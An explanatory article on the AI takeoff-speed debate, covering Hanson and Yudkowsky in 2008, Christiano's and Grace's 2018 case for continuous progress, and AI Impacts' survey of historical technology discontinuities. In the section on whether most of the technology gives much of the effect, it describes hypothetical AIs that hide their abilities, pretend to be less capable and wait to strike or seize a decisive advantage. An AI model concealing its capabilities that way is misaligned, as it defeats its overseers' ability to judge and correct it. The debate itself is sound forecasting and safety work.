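# The 2018 argument that AI capability would arrive continuously through useful intermediate systems

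## The dispute before 2018 and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. People who expect AGI mostly agree that it would change the world, but they have long disagreed about how the change would come. The period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones is called *takeoff*. Some expect a sudden takeoff, in which one project's system jumps from unremarkable to unstoppable while life elsewhere continues as normal. Others expect many groups to build and sell somewhat weaker systems first, so that the world would already look very different by the time AGI arrived.

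In February 2018 Paul Christiano and Katja Grace made the case against the sudden leap. Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, worked on training AI systems from human feedback. Grace ran AI Impacts, a small research group that gathers evidence about the future of AI. The best-known advocate of the sudden leap was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the mathematician Haggstrom (2013) called it Yudkowsky's brainchild in a blog post about the debate.

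Yudkowsky's view grew out of an older idea. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky opened a 2013 technical report on the subject with Good's 1965 paper. *Recursive self-improvement* is the loop in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better. The loop could run inside one computer cluster or across a whole industry, and Good's reasoning is consistent with either.

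### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In November and December 2008 Yudkowsky argued the point with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement. Both men thought that machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century and that its impact and risk would have almost no precedent. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1 percent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent.

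Yudkowsky expected a jump in AI capability that was both fast, taking weeks or hours, and local, happening inside one project. His main reason was feedback, which he explained with the example of a bond. Suppose a $100 bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest. The total received grows in a straight line, y = mt, and reaches $500 after fifty years. If the owner instead buys more bonds with each payment, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially. At the same 10 percent, compounded yearly, the gain after fifty years is about $11,600. In this analogy, an AI that improves AI is reinvesting, while human researchers who improve AI are spending the interest, since their own brains stay much as they were.

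Yudkowsky did not believe that equations like these describe a real self-improving system. He drew a rougher conclusion in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), that the loop should either die out, because each improvement leads to too few others, or run away. Only an oddly exact law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace that people could follow. A reader replied under the post that m can take any value, so the equation does not distinguish fast from slow improvement, and that nobody had estimated m. The reader was right about the equation, but Yudkowsky had other grounds for his conclusion, including the large gap in power between humans and chimpanzees.

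Hanson objected mainly to the word "local". He wrote that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson also thought Yudkowsky's growth mathematics left out too much, because in a real economy dozens of factors speed one another up while others slow them down, and the result is usually steady exponential growth, with rare shifts to a faster rate.

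Hanson counted three of those rare shifts (the arrival of humans, farming and industry), and in a 2011 live debate with Yudkowsky he said that each had made growth a hundred or more times faster. He gave at least even odds that the series would continue roughly as it had, but he doubted that the next shift would happen inside what Yudkowsky, borrowing a phrase, called "a brain in a box in a basement".

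### Three questions inside "fast or slow"

In this dispute, "fast" and "slow" can refer to at least three separate questions, and much of the confusion in the later debate comes from using evidence about one question to answer another.

One is speed by the calendar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom starts his clock at human-level AI and stops it at a radically superintelligent machine. He wrote the pace as a fraction:

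rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise steeply once a system passed "crossover", the point after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

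Grace was not persuaded, and she used Google to show how far off crossover might be. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster and its staff spent 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 percent of its time. Its next improvement would then arrive about 1.0005 times as quickly, which is a very weak feedback loop. To reach crossover, a project would have to supply more of its own useful inputs than the rest of the world does, and Grace saw little in Bostrom's chapter to show that an AI project would get there quickly.

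Hanson and Yudkowsky had already found that the length of a foom did not settle their dispute. Late in 2008, Yudkowsky said that a two-year foom would support his argument as well as a one-week foom. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. By then they were discussing secrecy and rivals instead of how long a foom would last.

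Progress is continuous if each new level is about where the past trend pointed. A *discontinuity* is an advance far above that trend, and AI Impacts measures its size by how many years of progress at the past rate it makes at once. Continuous progress can still be extremely fast. For example, an index of AI capability could start at 1 and take twelve months to double, with each later doubling taking four fifths as long as the one before.

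| Doubling | Time it takes | Months since the start | Level reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 12 months | 12 | 2 |
| 2nd | 9.6 months | 21.6 | 4 |
| 5th | 4.9 months | 40.3 | 32 |
| 10th | 1.6 months | 53.6 | 1,024 |
| 15th | 16 days | 57.9 | 32,768 |
| 20th | 5 days | 59.3 | 1,048,576 |

The first thousandfold gain takes about four and a half years and the next takes under six months. The index still passes through every value on the way up, and anyone who had worked out the rule from the first few doublings could have predicted the rest. Someone who assumed a steady doubling every year would have been badly surprised, so the forecast depends heavily on which curve one extrapolates. No real process could follow the rule forever, since it implies infinite capability at month 60, but one could follow it for long enough to matter.

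A large discontinuity can also have little effect on the world. If a technology that doubles in performance every twenty years one day improves eightfold, it makes sixty years of progress at once. But if few people use it and it then goes back to doubling every twenty years, the effect may be small.

In 2018, Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean something close to continuity, in which somewhat weaker AI would already have transformed the world before AGI arrived. He expected the change to take years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Other writers still defined takeoff speed by duration. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a "soft" takeoff as self-improvement over years or decades, measured from a threshold such as human level. Two people can therefore agree about every event and still disagree about whether the takeoff was slow.

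The remaining question is whether one group pulls ahead of all the others. Bostrom calls the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one party to dominate everyone else. Continuous progress does not rule this out. Suppose two projects follow the curve in the table, with one always three months behind the other. The leader is ahead by about a fifth at month 12, by a factor of about 16 at month 57.9, and by a factor of about 180 at month 59.3.

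Whether a gap like that would open in practice depends on how easily the follower can copy, buy or steal what the leader has. Hanson built his 2011 case on this. Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world, because it needed other places to trade with and they could copy it. Farming spread about half through farmers taking territory and half through neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Early humans displaced their rivals far more completely, which Hanson explained by saying that the two sides could share little. He thought information had leaked more easily since then. Yudkowsky answered that AI projects in 2011 looked more like separate species than like trading partners, because they mostly wrote their own code and took little from one another.

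Christiano was already connecting this question to speed in a comment on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post on Bostrom's next chapter. He considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would have only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could give one party a decisive lead, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

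### Why the answer matters

The dispute matters in practice largely because it affects how much warning people will get. If weaker systems are already upsetting whole industries, governments and the public will know that a major change is under way before the most dangerous systems exist. If capability jumps, most people may still think AGI is thirty years away when it arrives. Scott Alexander drew this contrast in his essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). He added that a gradual takeoff lets researchers experiment on systems slightly below human level, find out which safety methods fail, and try again. Before a sudden takeoff, they would have to get the methods right without such systems to test them on.

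A warning is less useful when little time is left to act on it. A government that became alarmed at month 48 of the imaginary curve, with the index at about 150, would have less than a year before the index passed a million. But if the climb is long and gradual, people get used to each step and may never become alarmed.

Rivals also offer some protection, because if several groups hold systems of similar strength, the others can resist one that goes wrong or an owner with bad intentions. But Alexander thought that with many competitors, ordinary political and economic struggle would decide the outcome, and nobody would really control it, whereas a single careful project that leapt ahead could do everything right without having to lobby anyone. He therefore advised that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less they should worry about perfecting every technical detail beforehand, and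 the more they should work on the capacity to steer governments and companies.

In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (24 February 2018), Grace asked whether advanced AI would let some small group of people or AI systems take over the world. She complained that ten years of argument had changed few minds, and wrote that much of the evidence seemed to be in personal conversations. So she began a public list of reasons to expect discontinuous progress near AGI and asked readers to send in any she had missed. She thought a takeover could happen without sudden progress in anything, though that seemed less likely. She did not yet find any of the reasons on her list very convincing, but plenty of people who had thought about the matter gave a local takeoff a substantial probability, so she thought she was probably missing something. She noted that Christiano had had basically the same idea at the same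 time, and linked to his account.

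## The argument of February 2018

Christiano published his account, a blog essay called "Takeoff speeds", on the same day as Grace's post. Her public list, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, gives a reply to each reason for expecting a jump. The two pieces reach much the same conclusion from different starting points. AI Impacts began with how rarely technologies of any kind jump far above their trend, then looked for something about AGI that would make a jump more likely. Christiano began with what people would do if they could build something slightly weaker than AGI.

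In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay section by section, live on a chat server, and the two then argued about it for a couple of hours. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is the transcript.

### The four steps

Christiano's main argument runs as follows:

1. For most things people want to do, a slightly worse version is easier to work out than the full version.
2. An AI slightly worse than an overwhelmingly powerful one would affect the world almost as much.
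3. People put money and effort where the gains are. If many of them want the thing, and the worse version is easier and nearly as good, someone will build the worse version first.
4. So AI with very large effects will arrive before AI with overwhelming effects.

Steps 1 and 3 closely follow a passage by Christiano, which is quoted twice in *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a later summary of the debate. The passage begins "For most X", so Christiano was describing a general pattern with exceptions, and he named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

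Yudkowsky hardly disputed the first step. He thought that people can almost always find a precursor in hindsight, but that it often turns out not to matter. The slightly worse AI may not be the one whose exciting result persuades a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling up. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second step. By "almost as much", Christiano meant economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

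Even if all four steps hold, they establish only the order of events. They would still hold if the very powerful AI came two hours before the overwhelming one. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's "before" implicitly meant five years, not five days. Christiano did think that AI capable of, say, 50 percent growth would come before AI capable of doubling the economy in a year, and that the gap was more likely to be years than months or decades.

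He explained in 2021 where such estimates came from. In any given field, AI output gradually becomes more useful until it matches human output. He thought AI would then take something like a year to become twice as impactful, because it should be improving about as fast when it matches people as it was shortly before. This assumption about the rate of improvement is separate from the four steps, so someone could accept them and reject it.

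### How investment smooths progress

A technology that improves smoothly can still jump in value when it crosses a threshold. Boats, for example, might improve a little every year until one year they can reach the next island. AI Impacts considered whether the value of AI could jump this way even if its technical performance did not, and concluded that there was a better theoretical reason to expect smoothness in value than in performance.

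Suppose current guns fire at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 is a hundred times more useful than one that fires at just under 500, but extra speed otherwise makes little difference. Manufacturers would know that a 500 m/s gun could sell for a hundred times the usual price, so they would be willing to make it even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Suppose an ordinary gun is worth $10 to its buyer and costs $9 to make, so it provides about $1.11 of value per dollar of production cost. If the first fast guns are worth $1,000 and cost $900 to make, gun speed has jumped fivefold but cost-effectiveness is the same. Cost-effectiveness rises later, as engineers find cheaper ways to make the fast gun.

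The example separates two kinds of measure. A *technical metric* measures physical or test performance, such as muzzle speed, and a *value metric* measures what people want from the technology, such as usefulness per dollar. Investors seek value, so their spending tends to smooth out sudden gains in it, while technical metrics can still jump. AI Impacts warned that the argument was theoretical and that they did not know how well the evidence supported it, though nuclear weapons seemed to fit.

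It also works only if the manufacturers know that the threshold is there and an expensive way of crossing it becomes available before a cheap one. If the first method anyone discovers is cheap, value jumps along with speed. Christiano gave a reason to think that AI meets the second condition. He argued that almost any task takes a great deal of computing power when it first becomes possible, and that improvements in technology then reduce the amount. The early, expensive version of an AI system would cost nearly as much to run as its work is worth.

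When Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to define a jump, Christiano answered in terms of money. He would be surprised if $X of research produced something worth far more than $X, although a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case selected for its success. He would also not be very surprised if a field spent $1 billion a year on a product and its profits went from nothing to $1 billion a year. He thought the crazy part of the sudden-takeoff story was a project spending $1 billion and then bringing in $100 billion a year.

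Christiano accepted that single projects find huge improvements all the time, but he thought this rarely happens at the leading edge of a well-funded field, where people have already taken the easy gains. His forecast therefore depends on people spending heavily on AI well before AGI arrives. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

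### Half the money, six months earlier

One argument for a jump is that whoever trains the first AGI should have enough computers to run a vast number of copies straight away, because training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. AI Impacts added that the search for a design worth training, which comes before training, takes even more. The world could therefore go from no AGIs to an enormous workforce of them almost overnight. Christiano discussed this argument under the heading "Train vs. test", where "test" means running the trained system.

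Christiano argued that someone else could have trained a slightly worse system first. If some group could spend $X to train a world-dominating AGI, then six months earlier somebody else could have spent $X/2 on an AGI able to "merely radically transform the world". He thought this would almost certainly have paid off, because the owner would have had half a year of absurd profits.

A rough calculation shows why he called them absurd. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so an AI that added even 1 percent to it would create about $500 billion of value in six months. If X were $10 billion, that would be a hundred times the cost of the smaller project, and the owner could give away most of the gains and still make a large profit. Christiano applied the same argument to military force. If a group sought a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less, earlier, to get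 a fairly large military advantage, and then used it to take the group's property.

AI Impacts compared copying AGI to copying other software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines at almost no cost, but it replaces players that were nearly as good, so not much changes. Human-level AI software written in 2018 would have changed more, because no computer was running anything close to it. But in that case the software itself would already have been a huge jump. Cheap copying can make an existing jump matter more, but AI Impacts could not see how it would create one.

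Yudkowsky replied that evolution could produce *Homo erectus*, a slightly worse human, before it could produce a human, but *Homo erectus* did not make six months of absurd profits. He thought the $X/2 sentence made sense only to someone who had already ruled out runaway self-improvement and every other threshold, so that half as much training would produce an AI that could do a half or a tenth as much. He also thought Christiano had assumed away the problem of control. In his view, any AI that could transform the world quickly despite bureaucratic resistance would be dangerous enough that its builders ought to hold it back.

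Yudkowsky was right about the logic. Christiano asserted, without arguing for it, that the half-price AGI would transform the world, which repeats the second step of his main argument. The example does illustrate how strong the incentive would be. If a weaker AGI would be nearly as useful, anyone who built it stood to make a great deal of money, and it would be strange if nobody had tried.

### More change, sooner

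Christiano headed one part of the essay "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He meant that at every date before superintelligence arrives, AI will have had more effect on the world if takeoff is slow. In a fast takeoff, the effects of weaker AI are negligible compared with those of superintelligence, and economic growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period at 30 percent. A slow takeoff includes that period. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 in both cases, the fast-takeoff economy is still growing at its usual rate in 2038, while the slow-takeoff economy may already be growing ten times as fast.

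Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because it holds the date of superintelligence fixed. Someone who expects a sudden jump may also expect it to come earlier, since no long climb has to happen first. On the graph Yudkowsky thought correct, the slow-takeoff line starts to rise a little before the fast-takeoff line peaks, but reaches the top later. People who believe in slow takeoff usually expect a longer wait from 2021 until the big effects than people who believe in fast takeoff.

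Yudkowsky's comparison is better for estimating how many years are left, and Christiano's is better for predicting what the world will be like when the most dangerous systems arrive. Christiano cared about the second question. He thought other people were planning for a world that looked like 2018 except that one group was about to pull ahead. He expected that crazy things would already be happening by then and that everyone would probably be alarmed.

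Yudkowsky doubted the alarm as well. He pointed out that during Covid-19, rich countries got most of their vaccines and then did not hurry to build more vaccine factories. He thought people who worried about AI were imagining that everyone else would react to strange events as they would.

The word "slow" has continued to mislead people. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Scott Alexander compared AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still a terrible place to ski. He was introducing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. In the model, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and clearly superhuman AI follows within another year.

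### Does most of the technology give much of the effect?

Yudkowsky thought that much of Christiano's essay rested on one mistaken intuition, that a design with 95 percent of the technology should have at least 10 percent of the impact. He asked for an example of an earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now had 10 percent of Amazon's market value. He also asked for a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, used all but one of the ideas of Bitcoin's inventor, and had handled a tenth as many transactions. He believed there were no such cases.

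He offered several reasons for the mismatch. A system built on 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the ability of a system built on all 20. Even when ability grows smoothly, its effects may not. Alexander illustrated this in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a third-tier journal, while the same tripling from 66 to 200 changes all of society.

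The world around an AI can also have thresholds. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good if the approval process takes years. Yudkowsky's more worrying example was an AI with aims of its own, which does nothing while it can hide only 95 percent of what its actions mean, because it expects to get caught, but may strike once it can hide everything. In a similar example from Alexander, an AI's IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and the AI expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best strategy is to lie low for a year and pretend to be less able than it is. Outsiders would see disappointing progress and then a catastrophe. This is a hard case for Christiano, because the third step of his argument relies on people knowing how useful their systems are.

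Yudkowsky also imagined a case of self-improvement, in which a company uses an AI internally, on a dozen experiments, to help build smaller AIs. The company applies the next version to itself, gets something noticeably better at building AI, and gives it ten times the computing power. A few steps later, the company has a deeply general AI that hides what it can do. The first system had almost none of the last one's effect, even though it contained nearly all of the same technology. Yudkowsky told this story to show that Christiano's premises allowed it, not to predict that it would happen.

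Christiano replied that he had no strong view about shares of technology and was making a claim about what systems can do. He argued that whatever the world-ending AI did, earlier systems could have done practically the same thing. If it could grow to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier another system could have done so in a month, and would have got there first. He thought AI would at some point double the productivity of the whole field of AI research, including its human researchers. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and saw no reason why this would happen only once it was doubling in ten seconds. He also expected no jump when the last human left the process, because by then that person would be adding only a little.

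He allowed for one exception. He thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing, because the unused ability would have built up in the meantime.

Amazon and Bitcoin are weaker examples than they first appear. Amazon began as an online bookshop and took decades to reach its present size. Bitcoin was small and hard to use in 2010, and became a big business over the following ten years. In both cases the slightly worse version was the same product a few years earlier, and its growth was public. Shoppers and traders tend to gather where others already are, so a competitor that is nearly as good may earn almost nothing. Its small market share is therefore little evidence of what a slightly worse machine could do. Yudkowsky granted that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest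 achievement.

Christiano's more general defence was that people optimise AI for usefulness, whereas a quality can change very suddenly if nobody has been trying to improve it. He used this to explain why human evolution, the strongest example on the other side, was a poor guide to AI. Alexander's analogy was a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to have a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cares about profit would not neglect such an obvious gain for years. One reader of the 2018 essay said, and Christiano agreed, that developers are always trading one quality for another, such as generality for speed. The best available combinations improve slowly, so nobody suddenly gets a system that is better in every way.

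AI Impacts gave a related answer to the idea that AGI, as a new kind of thing, might start out at a high level. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a tiny one first, but few people cared how wide a flying machine was. When a quality matters a lot, people have usually been pursuing it already by other means. For example, an AI with a new trait that revolutionised the economy would also be much better at turning resources into profit, which people have been working on for a long time.

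This argument assumes that developers can tell which improvements will be useful. Yudkowsky borrowed a term from the investor Peter Thiel, who argues that good start-ups depend on *secrets*, facts that people could discover but mostly have not. Yudkowsky said that in Christiano's world there are no secrets about AGI. Nobody can put $1 billion into the crucial approach before someone else has put in $100 million, because everyone sees its promise and invests as soon as it pays. Yudkowsky thought real inventions more often came from outside the main areas of investment. Huge sums may go into AI in general while a small group works on the odd prototype that matters, just as the Wright brothers spent a tiny amount compared with what the world spent on travelling machines. He could imagine AGI emerging where most of the money was going, but thought that a little less likely.

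Christiano has said that new approaches usually start out worse than the old ones and need work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may notice a new approach until it is ahead, but in a large one people tend to start investing well before then, so an observer can plot the progress of both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He mentioned one exception, a private project that does something like twenty person-years of work before announcing anything. Its progress looks sudden from outside, but he thought such surprises were getting smaller compared with the field as a whole.

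The answer also depends on how broadly one defines the field. Powered aeroplanes were an uncrowded field in 1903, but flight as a whole, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. After any surprise, a defender of Christiano can say that the inventors were working in an uncrowded field. To avoid this, Christiano has to name the crowded field in advance, and he usually chooses a broad one, such as making money or speeding up research.

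### AGI as a side-effect

Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily in it. Investment smooths progress only if it goes into the technology that ends up arriving. In theory, developers could build AGI by accident while working on something else, in which case nobody would have had a reason to build the weaker versions first, but Christiano did not find this plausible.

Yudkowsky was mostly indifferent to the question. He thought it was easier to build AGI on purpose than by accident, so he also expected a deliberate project to do it. But he expected the result to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale, because turning prototypes into products takes so long. Christiano did not believe in this "weird powerful prototype". He argued that if a machine could go straight from doing nothing to changing the world, smaller jumps of the same kind should already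 have appeared in other parts of AI.

### How sure Christiano was

Yudkowsky's broadest complaint was that the essay misplaced the burden of proof. He read it as assuming smooth progress by default, showing that each argument against it might fail, and then treating the default as established. He imagined an opposite essay that assumed fast takeoff and found possible faults in every argument for slow takeoff. He also complained that Christiano never described a concrete AI that could transform the economy for several years without leading to something far stronger.

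The complaint is partly fair. Christiano gave a mechanism, competition among people who want useful systems, and said the basic argument had a great historical track record, but he did not go through that record case by case. Alexander still thought the burden of proof fell on Yudkowsky. He wrote that someone who has walked across a gently sloping plateau for a thousand miles needs positive evidence to believe that a huge cliff is just out of sight, and that even three cliffs along the way would not make a much bigger one likely in the next mile.

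Christiano was less certain than his role in the debate suggests. He has put the chance of a fast takeoff, in which world output doubles within one year without first having doubled over four years, at about 30 percent. He gave 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme event that Yudkowsky expected. Although he thought slow takeoff more likely, these odds leave plenty of reason to prepare for both.

In 2018 he wrote that he did not feel he understood the case for fast takeoff, and he suspected he had left its best arguments off his list or put them badly. He said the arguments would have largely persuaded him if they had been anywhere near as strong as those for expecting nuclear weapons to be a jump.

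## How often past technologies jumped: the AI Impacts review and its survey of 38 trends

AI Impacts tried to check the historical record that Christiano had only mentioned. In its February 2018 review, it started from the *base rate*, or how often technologies of any kind jump far above their trend, and then considered whether anything about AGI justified a higher rate.

Jumps worth more than about ten years of past progress seemed rare to the researchers, who called the base rate "extremely low". They had verified around five and knew of several other likely ones, but had not finished looking. The cases they had documented were nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes.

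AI Impacts wanted natural measures that people were trying to improve, and it left out some jumps that were too easy to find. For example, the number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress at once. People can also invent measures so narrow or odd that they are bound to jump. Miles per dollar will be jumpier for one brand of scooter than for all scooters, and the world's stock of giant marshmallow unicorns might rise sharply if one rich person took an interest.

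Leaving out first appearances helps the case against jumps, since AGI would itself be a first appearance. The researchers defended the omission with their argument about the first aeroplane, that a jump in anything important should also show up in some older and broader measure.

### Eleven reasons to expect a jump

The review covers eleven arguments for a jump near AGI. None of them convinced the researchers, though they considered the question open.

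| Reason to expect a jump | Verdict | What would change the researchers' minds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hominid variation: humans achieve far more than other apes after a short stretch of evolution | Weak, because evolution was not selecting for the things humans excel at | Evidence that individual humans far surpass apes in abilities evolution was selecting for, and that this explains human success better than shared knowledge does |
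| Brain scaling: slightly larger brains seem to bring much greater ability, so more hardware might too | Weak, because developers would already be using huge amounts of hardware if it paid so well | The same evidence, and figures relating brain size to particular skills |
| Intelligence explosion: AI speeds up the research that improves AI | Unconvincing, because feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate | A strong reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop, or a model based on real quantities that shows one |
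| One algorithm: AI lacks a single simple insight | Weak, because people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare | A strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, and evidence that very simple inventions cause jumps |
| Deployment scaling: one AGI soon becomes a huge number of copies | A confusion, because copying enlarges a jump but does not start one | Some other large jump for copying to enlarge |
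| Train vs. test: the computers that train an AGI can run many copies of it | Weak for the same reason | A stronger version, which the researchers suspected they had missed |
| Starting high: a new kind of thing may be powerful from its first day | Unlikely on any measure people care about | A counterexample, or evidence that valuable technologies tend to start high |
| AlphaZero: one program mastered several board games | Open, because the researchers had not investigated it | A large jump in recent AI on a measure people had been working to improve |
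| Uneven skills: a machine that matches people at everything will far exceed them at some things | Answered, because people can use a partly able machine alongside their own skills | An overlooked pattern of such jumps, or a special reason to expect one with AGI |
| Payoff thresholds: smooth technical progress can suddenly become valuable | Weak, because investors spend more in advance when they expect a large gain | Very little, since even frequent jumps in value would not show that AGI is special |
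| Human-competition threshold: value leaps when machines overtake people | Weak, because human skill varies widely between people and tasks | Evidence that the human range is very narrow in some ability that matters everywhere |

AI Impacts' reply to the intelligence explosion argument is thin, given that the argument goes back to I. J. Good. AI Impacts granted that a fast enough feedback loop of AI improving AI would look much like a jump from outside, even if each step was only a little quicker than the last. It knew of no good reason to think the loop in AI would be exceptional, but added that such reasons probably existed because the topic was so widely discussed. Christiano did not need this reply, because he expected the loop to happen and argued only that its early stages would be visible.

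AI Impacts replied in more detail to the argument that uneven skills could cause jumps. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to use everywhere, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump as they become common. AI Impacts pointed out that machines usually help people before they replace them. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so self-driving cars will not make navigation jump. But the group conceded that this does not apply to every ability, since a driver cannot use a computer's speed while still doing the steering.

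### How the survey measured a jump

AI Impacts began collecting cases in 2015 and finished the main part of the work in April 2020. It recorded its findings in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a page it kept updating, and its rules in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes, and offered rewards. A strong historical example could earn $50 to $500, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. At the end of 2019, about fifty suggestions were still unexamined or only partly examined.

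For each case, the researchers needed a measure and historical data. There are usually many possible measures. For example, one can judge a cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, by how much cotton it cleans per worker per day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, or how many workers it injures. The researchers often had to settle for measures they could find data for.

They then estimated how fast the measure had been improving before each new record. They assumed that progress was either linear, adding the same amount each year, or exponential, growing by the same proportion each year, unless the data very clearly followed another shape. After a single jump they generally kept the old trend, but after two in a row they started a new and faster one. They calculated the size of each jump as follows:

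size in years = (new value − previous value) / past progress per year − years since the previous value

In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

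Subtracting the elapsed time means that catching up does not count as a discontinuity. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes the missing century of progress in a day, the discontinuity is zero.

AI Impacts counted a jump as a discontinuity if it equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and as a large one if it equaled more than a hundred. A trend drawn through a few scattered points is uncertain, so the next point can easily miss it. A researcher therefore also judged whether each new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, and if it did, AI Impacts called the discontinuity *robust*.

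### What the survey found

The researchers studied 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. They found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years' progress, spread over 20 of the trends. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and 14 were both robust and large. Those 14 occurred in 12 trends, or 32 percent of the 38 studied. Ten events produced all 14, since one event can raise several measures at once. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

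| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
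| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 for weapons |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | 500 |
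| A copper-oxide superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these jumps depend heavily on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was a huge improvement for short messages, but a ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired about 25 miles into the air. The previous record the researchers knew of was about one mile. But the gun had a small payload, needed new barrels frequently and was only accurate enough to hit a city. Grace thought such a gun might have been feasible for some time but not worth building until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians.

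Many famous inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin did not advance the decline in US syphilis deaths by more than ten years, because deaths were already falling and doctors already had an effective, though unpleasant, drug. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the data are too poor to be sure. The energy of particle accelerators, the capacity of transatlantic cables and the ratings of chess programs all rose fairly smoothly.

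The number of discontinuities varied greatly with the type of measure. Sixteen of the trends tracked product features, such as the size of a ship, that are desirable but not the main point. These trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The survey included only three measures of overall value, among them the price of books and the cost-effectiveness of explosives, and found no discontinuities in them. This would be expected if investment smooths value more than technical performance. But three trends is a small sample, and Grace warned that they were especially hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

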